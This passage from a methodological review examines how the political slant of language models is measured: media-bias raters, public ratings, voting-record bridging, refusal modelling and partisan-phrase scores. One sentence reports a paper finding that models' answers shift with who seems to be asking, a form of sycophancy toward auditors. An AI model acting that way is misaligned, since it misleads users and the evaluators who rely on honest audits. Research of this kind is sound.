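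That definition differs between raters. AllSides bases it on how Americans perceive an outlet. DomainDemo puts zero where Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to share a site. Ad Fontes defines its scale by the positions of current US elected officials, so the meaning of a score can shift as the parties change. Ad Fontes rates foreign outlets by the politics of their own countries, so a British newspaper and an American one with the same score may support quite different policies.

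Even within one system, articles with very different content can score zero. Otero and colleagues explain that an article can be rated in the middle because it argues for a centrist position, balances opposing views, reports facts with little comment or is not about politics. They do not present the middle as neutral or best. A language model that refuses to discuss politics and one that explains both sides carefully could get the same score on such a scale.

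### The choice of events and the way outlets describe them

An outlet can slant its coverage through which events it reports and how it describes them. Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, measured the two separately in about 350,000 items on vaccines that Italian news sources published on social media between 2016 and 2021. They trained a classifier to label each item by its stance on vaccines and by whether the event it covered was adverse, neutral or positive.

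A latent-space model then estimated each outlet's position from its publishing record. One set of positions describes narration, which is how favourably the outlet treats vaccines when it covers an adverse or positive event. The model's intercepts describe selection, which is how inclined the outlet is to cover each kind of event. An outlet that reported every side effect in neutral language and ignored every successful trial would have balanced narration but very unbalanced selection.

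Galeazzi and colleagues compared the results with third-party labels of outlets as reliable or questionable, based on assessments by NewsGuard and Italian fact-checkers. The labels matched narration closely but selection much less well. Questionable outlets favoured adverse events, and most of the reliable ones were fairly balanced. But a small group of strongly pro-science outlets, also labelled reliable, covered positive events far more than adverse ones.

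Part of the mismatch comes from how the study measures selection. Its index is the distance from equal coverage in either direction, so an outlet with an inclination of 2 towards adverse events and 1 towards positive ones gets the same index as an outlet with those values reversed. A label that mostly identifies outlets on the adverse side cannot match this index closely.

Galeazzi and colleagues also describe the labels as skewed towards pro-vaccine narration and positive events, and they see the method as a way to test raters for ideological bias. Such bias is harder to establish, because the skew may reflect accuracy. The evidence favours vaccines, so reliable reporting will often favour them too. In addition, the labels concern reliability, and left–right ratings might behave differently.

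The distinction still matters for left–right ratings. Galeazzi and colleagues argue that selection becomes visible only in a large body of coverage over a long period. A survey respondent who reads a few articles cannot know what the outlet left out. Ad Fontes partly addresses this by often choosing articles from different outlets on the same day, so its analysts can see which stories each outlet featured.

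The selection of events matters less in a chatbot's answers because users usually choose the subject. But an answer can still include some considerations and omit others, and people may judge its slant on that basis.

### Asking the public to rate language models

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had members of the public rate language models directly. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments (18 per person) of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which models had produced them, and judged whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. The researchers then averaged the judgments.

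*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two models' answers to one question, whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model, prompted to be neutral, gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that Americans remain divided.

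On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The average perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Prompting the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

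The agreement between Democrats and Republicans makes it less likely that the result comes only from conservative respondents. The averages still depend on the sample, because a larger share of Republicans would move them left. The head-to-head format could also understate the lean if most answers lean left, because a mildly left-leaning answer may look neutral beside a strongly left-leaning one.

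Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that perceived slant is only one criterion for judging political answers. Respondents may see a factually correct answer as slanted, or a false one as neutral. The researchers doubt that such misperceptions explain their results, because most of their questions concern conflicts of values that facts cannot settle, and members of both parties saw slant across many topics. Hall also says that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. A neutral answer can also favour the status quo.

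Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports a second round with models released by late summer 2025, in which respondents rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown, so the parties agreed less than the overall result might suggest. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which also develops language models. He also reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from people's.

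### Organisations that rate chatbots

AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check describe procedures for rating media, and Media Bias/Fact Check also describes how it rates politicians. None of them describes a procedure for rating chatbots. Ad Fontes does use machine learning, but to rate news articles, around 150,000 a day for its business customers.

Forum AI does rate chatbots, and its benchmark, presented in *Introducing NewsBench*, covers accuracy, bias and the sources behind an answer. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. This figure doesn't measure slant, because an answer could fail on sources alone.

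In Forum AI's test, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In the second round of public ratings by Hall and his colleagues, however, Grok was the most left-leaning model. Both results could be accurate, because xAI had months to change the model behind the Grok name between the two tests, and Forum AI asked about news while Hall and his colleagues asked about political values.

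The Washington Post also published a test in June 2026, in which ChatGPT overwhelmingly presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). A critical replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, got similar results for ChatGPT with the newspaper's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. The share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% when the author removed the rest of the system prompt, which included an instruction to write at a ninth-grade level. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, so the test may have measured which argument ChatGPT gives when it has space for only one.

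## Placing language models among legislators and voters with shared votes and survey questions

Researchers can place a language model on the same ideological scale as people by asking it questions that those people have already answered. Political scientists call this bridging and have long used it to compare groups that seldom vote on the same measures, such as the House and the Senate.

Suppose voting records show that legislators to the right of −1 on a left–right scale mostly support bill A, those to the right of 0 mostly support bill B, and those to the right of +1 mostly support bill C. A language model that supports A and B but opposes C probably belongs between 0 and +1. Real votes don't divide legislators this neatly, so researchers use many more bills and an ideal-point model to estimate the position.

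### From a prompt to a position

Aldahoul and colleagues bridged 43 language models to members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a bill, court case or survey question that people have answered on the record.
2. Describe it in a prompt that also gives the model a role and a short list of answers. For bills, the role was a member of the House and the answers were "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain".
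3. Record the reply as a yes, a no or a missing answer.
4. Add the model's replies to the table of human answers as a new row.
5. Estimate the positions from the table.

The last step can fit the line to people and models together, or fit it to people's answers alone and then place the models on it. The larger group mostly determines the loadings, so the choice hardly matters for the survey, which has 60,000 voters. It could matter a lot for the Supreme Court, where Aldahoul and colleagues fitted 40 models together with only 16 justices. Of the 1,749 cases, 305 also have no recorded votes by individual justices, so they show how the models differ from one another but cannot link them to the justices. Refitting the line to the justices alone would show how much including the models affects the results.

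### Where the 43 models fell

The three comparisons used different people, questions and scaling methods, and a few models dropped out of each one.

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,327 members since 2007 | 16 justices, 2006–2026 | 60,000 survey respondents |
| Shared items | 1,221 floor votes | 1,749 cases | 46 policy questions from 2022 |
| Scaling method | W-NOMINATE, two dimensions | Item response model, one dimension | Principal components analysis |
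| Position of the models | Mostly between the parties | Left of the moderate conservatives | All on the Democratic side |

W-NOMINATE, which developed from Poole and Rosenthal's original work, gives each bill two positions, one for passing and one for failing, and assumes that members usually vote for the one nearer their own. The standard vote model is an item response model. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents.

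When placed among members of Congress, the models covered nearly the whole gap between the parties on the main dimension. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 were among the most conservative models, and Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Calme 3.3 3B were among the most liberal. The position of Llama 3.2 1B probably has little to do with politics, because when the researchers reordered the options, its votes on bills matched its original votes no more often than chance.

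Aldahoul and colleagues also report that most models were more liberal than the typical Democrat on a second dimension, which they associate with civil rights. This result is hard to interpret because they describe the upper end of that dimension as conservative but place most models above the Republicans on it.

On Supreme Court cases, every model fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and a few fell to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. These results exclude eight of the 40 models because they answered "Neither" in more than half the cases. The lean was smaller in a simpler comparison, where most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because many decisions are unanimous or close to it.

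The models' liberal lean was clearest in the survey. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, and every model scored below zero. GPT-4o and three others were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were close to the average weak Democrat.

The models' ranking changed from one set of questions to the next. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey. Missing answers may explain part of this, because the model took a side on fewer than a fifth of the survey questions when the researchers reworded the instructions.

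### What an average over topics hides

The table uses three invented actors and two topics to show how strong views can cancel out. The last two columns give the probability of a conservative answer to a question with a loading of 1 and no general tilt towards either answer.

| Actor | Policing | Health care | Average | Conservative answer on policing | Conservative answer on health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
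| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

All three language models average zero, so a statistical model that used only the average would predict 0.50 on every question. It would not capture that B and C are predictable on each topic and give opposite answers. A user who asks B about policing will usually get a conservative answer, even though B's average is zero.

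Aldahoul and colleagues found real models that resemble B. They scored each model on eight survey topics, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table gives their results for four models, with a plain average of the eight scores in the last row.

| Topic | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
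| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
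| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Phi 3.5 MoE and Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged close to the median voter. But Phi was to the right of strong Republicans on guns and policing and to the left of strong Democrats on climate. GPT-4o was liberal on nearly every issue.

Some models take strong positions in both directions, but strong positions on the left are far more common. Across all models and topics, about half the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

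These benchmarks are also easier to exceed than they sound. The average strong Democrat gives some conservative answers, so a model that gives the liberal answer to every question on a topic will score further left than that average. Some topics also have few questions. Immigration has four, and most models scored close to 0, 0.5 or 0.94 there, which suggests that changing one answer can move a model about half the distance between the parties.

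Aldahoul and colleagues also measured consistency. They coded liberal answers as −1 and conservative ones as +1, and took the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. The variance is 0 if all the answers are on the same side and 1 if they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79, so the models were more consistent on the survey than the typical voter. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73%.

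Results differed for bills and court cases, where the variance measured how evenly a model's votes divided between the Republican majority's side and the Democratic majority's side. The median was 0.99 for court cases, or roughly a 55–45 split, and 0.66 for bills, or about 79–21, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe both as close to even. They suggest that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its description. If so, some models that look moderate on these items may not have recognised which answer was the conservative one.

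Averages also hid slanted answers in ordinary conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 1,019 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT to five other models, and had three further models judge the answers. All three judges gave valid ratings for 883 of the questions. Grok 4.1 Fast had a small net liberal lean of 7 percentage points, almost the same as the original ChatGPT answers. But the judges classed 34% of Grok's answers as either liberal or conservative, compared with 19% of ChatGPT's. The judges agreed only modestly, so these figures are rough. In a separate experiment, the models shifted people's views only when the researchers told the models to argue for one side.

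### Motions from three European parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used parties instead of individuals as the reference points. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with nine parties, and 2,480 Spanish motions with ten. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. Eight general models and two built for Norwegian or Spanish voted for or against the motions, and could also abstain on the Spanish ones. Most were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

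Chen and colleagues turned votes into positions using the Chapel Hill experts' scores for each party. One score covers economic left and right, and the other covers culture, from green and libertarian at the low end to traditional and nationalist at the high end.

An ordinary regression cannot estimate separate weights for thousands of motions from about a dozen parties. Partial least squares gets around this by combining the motions into a few weighted sums, and giving more weight to motions on which the parties' votes follow the expert scores. Take three parties with economic scores of 2, 5 and 8, or −3, 0 and +3 after subtracting the average. If the first two vote for a motion (+1) and the third votes against it (−1), the motion's weight is proportional to

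(−3)(+1) + (0)(+1) + (+3)(−1) = −6

A vote for this motion moves an actor to the left. If only the middle party opposes a motion, the sum is zero and the motion has no influence. Principal components analysis might give such a motion a large weight, because it depends only on variation in the votes.

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to the parties alone and then applied them to the language models. As a test, they left out one party at a time and predicted its expert scores from its votes. The predictions explained between 81% and 97% of the variation in those scores.

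In all three countries the models clustered in the centre or centre-left on economics, well away from the conservative and far-right parties. In Norway they were close to the Labour Party and the parties to its left, and in Spain they were nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. In the Netherlands the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, while the progressive Dutch parties scored about 1 to 2 on culture. The models' Dutch culture scores do not fit the paper's overall conclusion that the models hold progressive cultural positions.

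The Dutch models' votes nevertheless agreed most often with left-wing parties. Noise is one possible reason for the mismatch. If a model votes almost at random on many motions, those votes largely cancel out in the weighted sums, and the model tends to land near the middle even if its remaining votes lean left.

Naming the party nearest to a model can also suggest more precision than the data support. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* compared six models with eight Swedish parties on 97 propositions, and the Social Democrats were nearest to all six.

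In this 2026 paper, however, Claude's average distance was 1.48 points from the Social Democrats and 1.54 from both the Greens and the Centre Party, on a scale that spans four points. No such difference remained statistically significant for any of the six models after correction for the number of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues also varied the party named as a motion's proposer while keeping the text the same. Most models became less supportive when the named proposer was a conservative or far-right party. A model's vote can therefore depend on the party label as well as the policy, though a legislator might react in the same way.

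### Refusals as a separate trait

Many models decline to take sides, and how analysts handle these refusals can decide the result. Suppose a model refuses 92 of 100 questions and gives six liberal answers and two conservative ones. With liberal answers coded as −1 and conservative ones as +1, the model looks clearly left-leaning if the analyst drops the refusals (an average of −0.5) but almost neutral if the analyst counts them as zeros (−0.04).

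Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, model refusals separately. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues and tested six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that they trained. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model then classified each response as a refusal or as one of four levels of agreement.

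The first stage estimates how prone each model is to refuse:

P(model refuses statement j) = σ(a_j(r − b_j))

Here r is the model's tendency to refuse, b_j is the level of r at which it refuses statement j half the time, and a_j measures how sharply the statement separates models that refuse from those that answer. The second stage uses only the remaining responses to estimate a left–right position from the four levels of agreement, without assuming the steps between them are equal.

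GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 92.55% of its responses and Llama in 55.02%. The rates for the four slanted versions ranged from 0.42% to 12.56%. In the second stage, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed.

The refusal rates support part of that conclusion, since a model that rarely takes a side gives users few openly partisan answers. The evidence that GPT-3.5 is balanced when it takes a side is weaker, because it answered only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical round, and those may not represent the rest. The 630 sets of responses also come from only six models, so the weights mostly reflect what separates the liberal versions from the conservative ones. Because no people answered the statements, the results cannot place a model among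 voters.

### What a requested vote leaves out

A model's "vote" is a word or sentence that it writes on request. The model has no constituents or party whip and faces no consequences if the bill passes, so its vote is behavioural data in form only. In Aldahoul and colleagues' data, the median member of Congress voted with their party's majority about 95% of the time. Some of that unity comes from party discipline, which affects the estimated loadings of bills but has no counterpart in a language model. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking.

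A general tendency to say yes or no can look like ideology. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, asked four models to vote on 47 proposals without giving them a political identity. Two supported all but four proposals and a third supported all but one. These voting records were closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups. Kreutner and colleagues connect this result with earlier findings of a progressive lean, but a model that voted yes on everything would also resemble whichever groups supported the most proposals.

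Part of the tendency to vote yes came from the prompts, which described each proposal through mostly favourable speeches. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced them with speeches taking the opposite side, yes votes fell from 43 to 32 for the larger Llama model and from 46 to 38 for the smaller one. The two Qwen models' votes did not change.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the opposite habit on Swiss referendums. Given official summaries of 48 national referendums, Grok voted no on 94% and Mistral on 83%. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, which suggests a habit of voting no rather than a left–right position.

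Barmettler also compared the referendum votes with answers to a questionnaire completed by 184 members of the Swiss parliament. Models tended to agree most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but the majority agreed most with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. A model's questionnaire position did not predict its referendum votes (correlation −0.25), but with only eight models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.55, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The questionnaire also offered four answers and the referendums only two. Even so, the shift is a reason not to use survey answers to predict how a model would respond to a detailed proposal.

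### Testing whether questions work the same way for models

Bridging depends on measurement invariance, which means that people and models at the same position are equally likely to give a particular answer to a question. A question that violates this shows differential item functioning.

Suppose voters at −1 on the ideological scale support more spending on border security with probability 0.12, and voters at +1 with probability 0.88. If models at those positions support it with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, they favour this policy more than their other answers predict. If the probability is 0.50 at both positions, the question does not measure ideology in models.

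To test for this, an analyst fits the data twice. The first fit uses the same α and η for people and models on every question, and the second gives the models separate values for one question. If the second fit is clearly better, that question works differently for the two groups. The other questions serve as anchors that keep people and models on the same scale.

The test needs anchors, which some datasets lack. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which combines surveys from 155 countries, reports no formal test because no question appeared in every survey programme with enough respondents. Studies like that of Aldahoul and colleagues have plenty of shared questions but only a few dozen models, many from the same families, so they provide little information for estimating separate values.

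The test also cannot detect a shift that affects every question equally. If training made models choose the more liberal answer to every question for reasons unrelated to ideology, the fit would place all the models further left. A tendency to say yes is easier to detect if yes is the liberal answer to some questions and the conservative answer to others.

Personality tests show that the concern is realistic. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 20,993 people with 56 models on 300 questions. People differed mainly in the traits that the questions were meant to measure, while models differed mainly in response habits, such as preferring certain numbers whatever the question. Five models gave the same number every time. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires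 as if they were particular employees. The models used a narrower range of answers than the real employees. Neither study covers political questions, where models may behave differently.

### Votes that models may have read about

Past votes may also be in a model's training data. Some of the bills that Aldahoul and colleagues used date from 2007, and news reports and official records have described many of them since. A model might base its answer on Democrats' support for a bill, or vote yes because the bill passed. Its answer would then partly reflect the record of the vote, not just its response to the policy.

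In Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. A model with centrist positions would often side with the majority, but such a high rate in close contests raises the possibility that the referendum results were in its training data.

Kreutner and colleagues tried to limit the leakage of vote results into training data by choosing Llama models whose training data ended before the first vote in their study, in January 2024. They could not do the same for the Qwen models, whose developer has not disclosed a cut-off date. They considered leakage unlikely because the Qwen models predicted votes less accurately than the Llama models. This is weak evidence, since a less capable model could have been trained on the results and still predicted poorly. A stronger check would compare the same model's estimated position on votes from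 before and after its training data ended.

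## Scoring model responses with text measures built for news outlets

The most direct way to compare a language model's slant with that of newspapers is to score its text with a measure that works for newspapers, then convert the score into a bias rating using a formula fitted to outlets that already have ratings. This method requires only ordinary prose from the model, not votes or survey answers. But the conversion is valid only if a given score indicates the same slant in a chatbot's answer as in a news article.

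### Partisan phrases in model responses

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied Gentzkow and Shapiro's approach to 28 language models. He collected remarks from the Congressional Record of 2010–2022, removed common words and procedural terms such as "yielded", and ranked two-word phrases by χ². To exclude phrases that are rare outside Congress, he kept only those among the 200,000 most common in a sample of New York Times articles, minus the top 100. The final lists contain 1,000 phrases per party, including "gun violence" and "voting rights" for Democrats and "southern border" and "government spending" for Republicans.

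Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, such as senators, judges and journalists. Of the 5,160 texts per model, 84% are about public figures. The phrase score therefore depends heavily on how a model describes these figures, even though the policy recommendations are closer to what people usually mean by political slant.

To score a model, Rozado compared how often it used each phrase with how often each party did. He measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

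JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are two lists of phrase shares, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the shares in a list are spread over the phrases. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they share no phrases. The model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its wording is closer to the Democrats'.

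Suppose the lists held only "gun violence" and "southern border". Democrats use the first phrase 80% of the time and the second 20%, Republicans do the reverse, and a model uses the first 60% and the second 40%. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of −0.09.

All 20 conversational models in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were closer to the Democrats. The six base models, which were trained to predict web text but not to act as assistants, leaned the same way but much less. Rozado also tested two models that he had trained to be partisan. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones.

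LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme of the two. Rozado's other explanation is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, ordinary prose about politics would get a negative score whatever its slant, and zero would not be the middle of the scale. The New York Times filter could add to this problem if it removed Republican phrases that the newspaper avoids, but the cut-off of 200,000 phrases is loose, so the effect may be small.

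### The check against news outlets

Rozado tested the measure on one million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He scored each outlet for each year, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' AllSides ratings. This is good evidence that the phrases distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning news.

The correlation is less precise than you would expect from the number of articles. The seven scores for each newspaper are not independent, because its style and rating change little from year to year. If the data are equivalent to about 48 independent observations, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.67 to 0.88.

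A correlation does not depend on where zero falls, so this one cannot show that a score of zero is centrist. A better reference point is the average score of the outlets that AllSides rates as Center. If those outlets averaged −0.05, a model at −0.05 would use partisan phrases much as they do, even though its score is negative. Rozado used the outlets to validate the measure but did not convert the models' scores into AllSides ratings. His results show that conversational models sound more like Democrats than Republicans in Congress, but not that they are to the left of centrist news outlets.

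### A plain average of four measures

The phrase score is one of four measures in Rozado's final index. A language model graded two others, the viewpoints in the policy recommendations and the sentiment towards public figures. The fourth is the average result of three political orientation tests, which each model took ten times. Rozado converted each measure to standard deviations from its mean and took their unweighted average.

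Gemma 1.1 2B was the least left-leaning conversational model on this index, followed by Grok Beta, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most left-leaning. Google made both Gemma and Gemini, and the larger Gemma 1.1 7B came 16th out of 20. A model's developer was therefore a poor predictor of its rank. All six base models scored closer to the centre than any conversational model. Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a political lean, and that a different mix of measures might give a different ranking.

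A plain average gives each measure a quarter of the weight, however well or badly it reflects slant. Joint scaling would estimate the weights from the data. In the simplest version, each measure k of model m is

z_mk = λ_k x_m + error

where x_m is the model's position and λ_k is the measure's loading. The best weight for a measure is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.9 with the true position, two have a correlation of 0.3, and all the errors are independent. Joint scaling would give each of the better measures about 14 times as much weight as each of the others. The combined score would then have a correlation of 0.95 with the true position, compared with 0.85 for a plain average.

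In practice the gain could be smaller or even negative. Twenty conversational models is a small sample for estimating loadings, and the errors in Rozado's data are probably not independent, because three of the four measures use the same generated texts. If a language model happened to write unusually warm comments about Democratic senators, both its phrase score and its sentiment score could move left. Unlike a plain average, a joint model that assumed independent errors would then give those two measures too much weight.

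Neither method would put the full index on the same scale as news outlets, because a newspaper can't take a political orientation test. Only measures that apply to both outlets and models, such as the phrase score, could link the two.

### Summaries compared with left and right coverage

Summaries give more control over subject matter, because the analyst chooses the article the model summarises. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) took 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. They asked four models to summarise each centrist report in a neutral tone, then compared each summary with the left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same event.

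They compared texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity between lists by their cosine, as Garz and colleagues did with word counts. If a summary has a similarity of 0.80 to the left-leaning report and 0.81 to the right-leaning one, it is 0.01 closer to the right-leaning report.

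Most summaries were about equally similar to both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly to the right of the other three models, by 0.005 for GPT-4o mini, 0.004 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.003 for Qwen2.5 7B. Those three did not differ significantly from one another. The largest gap is only 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, Gemini's summary was further right than GPT-4o mini's for about 56% of events, compared with 50% expected by chance.

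These comparisons between models are fairly reliable, because all four summarised the same reports. It is harder to say whether any one model leans left or right overall, because the centrist reports may themselves be closer to one side's coverage, and a faithful summary would share that lean. Scoring the centrist reports in the same way would provide a baseline.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, used the models' own partisan writing as the reference. Four older models wrote default, pro-Democratic and pro-Republican summaries of 20,344 articles on five divisive issues. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the default summaries from each partisan set. If a classifier is right 55% of the time for the Democratic set and 58% for the Republican set, the default summaries are harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones,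 and the index, which is the first accuracy minus the second, is −3 points.

The index averaged −2.83 points across models and issues, and the most negative value was −9.49, for Google's PaLM 2 on gun control. This suggests a mild Democratic lean, but the index depends on how each model writes partisan summaries. A model that exaggerates Republican views more than Democratic ones would get a negative index even if its default summaries were balanced. Because these reference texts differ between models, the index is less suitable than Zhang and colleagues' measure for ranking the models.

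### Why a good measure for outlets may rank models poorly

A correlation depends on how widely the actors differ as well as on the accuracy of the measure. News outlets range from the far left to the far right. If language models are closer together, the same measurement errors will change their ranking more.

As an illustration, suppose a text score equals an outlet's true position plus a random error. If the outlets' positions have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation with the scores is 0.80, the error has a standard deviation of 0.75. For a group whose positions have standard deviation s, the correlation is then

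r = s / √(s² + 0.75²)

With s = 0.3, it falls to 0.37. The last column of the table shows how often the scores would put two randomly chosen members of the group in the right order, assuming normal distributions.

| Standard deviation of positions | Correlation with text score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

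An analyst can ask a model for far more text than a newspaper prints, which reduces the error that comes from small samples. If that removed half of the error variance, the correlation for s = 0.3 would rise to 0.49. More text would not reduce errors that recur in every text, such as those caused by a model's tendency to use a phrase that happens to be on one party's list.

Researchers do not know how widely models spread on the outlets' scale. On congressional bills, the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested covered nearly the whole gap between the parties. Evidence from news summaries is mixed. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise articles under different instructions and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. Those that did not get the label their instructions called for were usually labelled "center". Among summaries meant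 to lean right, Gemini labelled 83% of Grok 4's as right-leaning but only 7% of Qwen 3's.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reached the opposite conclusion from summaries that each covered several articles, finding that 13 models underrepresented centrist content and overrepresented partisan content. Their models, tasks and scoring differed from those of Kennedy and colleagues, who had Gemini label each summary as a whole. For one of their main measures, Huang and colleagues split each summary into sentences and labelled each sentence with a classifier trained on AllSides-rated news. A single sentence gives the classifier little evidence, but the classifier must still choose a label. Neither study settles how far apart the models are, and doing so would require applying both scoring methods to the same summaries.

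### From a text score to a position

The joint model of Casarin and colleagues gives another way to convert text into a position. Its text equation predicts a score from an outlet's position, and an analyst can solve it for the position instead:

x = (log(L / (1 − L)) − γ0) / γ1

As before, L is the text score and φ its precision. The standard error of the position is approximately

1 / (γ1 √(L(1 − L)(1 + φ)))

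With the values that Casarin and colleagues used in their simulation (γ0 = −0.1, γ1 = 0.5 and φ = 200), a language model with a text score of 0.60, for example, would have an estimated position of 1.01, with a standard error of 0.29. This would put it clearly to the right of the average outlet, which is at 0.

If the loading γ1 is only 0.05, the standard error becomes ten times as large, 2.9, and the estimated position rises to 10, far beyond any real outlet. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the estimate to about 1.1. But the standard error would then be about 0.94, hardly smaller than the prior's, so the text would add little information about the position.

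Most of the real data are closer to the second case, because the text loading was clearly different from zero only for Italy. For the outlets, data on shared commenters made up for this, but a language model placed by text alone would depend entirely on the text equation, which was the weakest part of the study of news outlets.

Scoring more text would reduce random error, but it would not correct the bias that arises if the equation's coefficients are wrong for language models. Averaging 100 independent scores would reduce the standard error from 2.9 to 0.29, even with the small loading. But suppose chatbots' ordinary style raises their γ0 from −0.1 to 0. The expected score of a centrist chatbot would then be 0.50, while that of a centrist outlet would be 0.475. An analyst who used the outlets' equation would place the chatbot 0.2 too far right if γ1 is 0.5, and 2 too far right if γ1 is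 0.05.

### Whether wording means the same in news and in chatbot answers

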